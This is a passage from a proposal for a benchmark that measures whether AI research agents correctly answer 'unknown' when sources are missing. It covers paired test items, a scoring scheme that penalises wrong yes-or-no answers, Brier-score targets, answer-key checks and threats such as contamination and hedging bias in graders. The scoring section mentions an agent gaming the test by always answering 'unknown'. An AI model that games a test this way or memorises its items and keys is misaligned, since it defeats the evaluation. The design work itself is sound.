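| Key for B | "Unknown", because the register doesn't cover April to June | "Unknown", with a 41% chance that Reyl had left |

The 41% comes from the same calculation as in the earlier director example, with even odds at the start and a website that reports 30% of departures.

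In other items of the second kind, the director has stayed, and version A contains a recent interview with the director in that role. Version B should hide this interview too, because otherwise an agent could learn that a hidden source always means a departure. The proportions should be set so that the director has left in 41% of these items. An agent that gives a 41% chance of departure for each will have an average Brier score of 0.24. One that treats the lack of any mention of a departure on the website as near proof that the director stayed, and gives a 5% chance, will average 0.37.

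| Part | Size | Measures | What the size allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage pairs, like item 1 | 200 pairs | Both closure error rates; pairs fully right | A result of 60% of pairs is accurate to about 7 points either way |
| Hidden-source pairs, like item 2 | 200 pairs | Right answers with the source shown; abstention with it hidden; Brier score | The same accuracy for the share of pairs fully right |
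| Past questions about real institutions | 250 | Brier score | An 80% chance of telling a justified 84% from an inflated 97% |
| Coverage estimates from matched lists | 40 | Hit rate and width of 90% intervals | A well-calibrated agent would nearly always hit 32 to 39 |

For the first two parts, a correct answer earns 1 point, including a justified "unknown". An unnecessary "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong "yes" or "no" loses 3 points. An agent that always answered "unknown" would average 0.5 points on the coverage pairs, so the score should appear next to the under-closure rate, which would be 100% for that agent.

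The agent should attempt each item in three separate sessions: without searching, with searching, and with the relevant documents provided. The session without searching shows what it remembers. If the agent succeeds only when it receives the documents, it has trouble finding them.

To set a human baseline, 15 experienced researchers, such as archivists, reference librarians and reporters, could each answer 20 items, spending half an hour per item. That would take 150 hours and provide three answers for each of 100 items. No researcher should see both versions of a pair, because the difference would reveal what the item tests. If all three researchers disagree with the answer key on an item, someone should check the key.

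The 250 past questions would be the hardest part to collect, because each answer must have been published after the newest model's training ended. A first version might have only 50 questions, so it could detect only large differences in calibration.

### Threats to the result

Agents could answer questions about real institutions from memory instead of searching, which would seriously undermine the test. Without any search tool, GPT-5 answered 26% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly and o3 answered 20%, while the other models answered less than 8%. *BrowseComp-Plus* suggests that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on the original questions. The tester can remove questions that an agent answers correctly without searching, but an agent will get many yes-or-no questions right by luck. Asking for a detail, such as the date of the departure or the name of the successor, makes a lucky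 guess much less likely.

Test items can also leak after publication. *BrowseComp-Plus* cites research that found 3% of the answers to another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A fixed collection stops an agent from looking up the answers during the test but doesn't keep them out of its training data. The tester should keep half of the items private and regularly replace the invented institutes.

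Wrong "unknown" labels would hurt the best agents most. With the proposed points, an agent that finds an answer the tester missed loses 3 points, while one that gives up gains 1. Before settling the answer key, the tester should pay people to look for answers and have several different agents search as well. The tester can then check a random sample of the labels to estimate how many are still wrong. If all 60 labels in a sample are right, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the labels are wrong.

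The grader should score the answer and the probability, not how cautious the wording is. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. To check the grader, the tester can submit the same answer and probability in cautious and blunt wording. Both versions should get the same score.

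Automatic grading works better when the answer format is fixed. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, agreement between the GPT-5.5 grader and people was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For precise and "not available" answers, it was above 0.90. Most disagreements were over answers given as ranges.

Finally, skill with staged gaps may not transfer to real ones. Chandradevan and colleagues note that real questions may be unanswerable for other reasons, such as outdated facts or private data, and that agents may respond differently to these. Deleting sources at random also does not imitate an institution that withholds bad news. The tester could instead copy the pattern of a documented gap, such as the one the 2008 antidepressant study found in the journals, where nearly all the missing trials had negative or questionable results.

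The past questions can test whether performance on the staged part carries over to real events. If six agents finish in the same order on both parts, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two random orders would match only 1 time in 720. But a generally stronger agent would probably lead on both parts anyway. It would be more convincing if agents that over-close on staged items also gave too low a probability to real events that official sources had left out.
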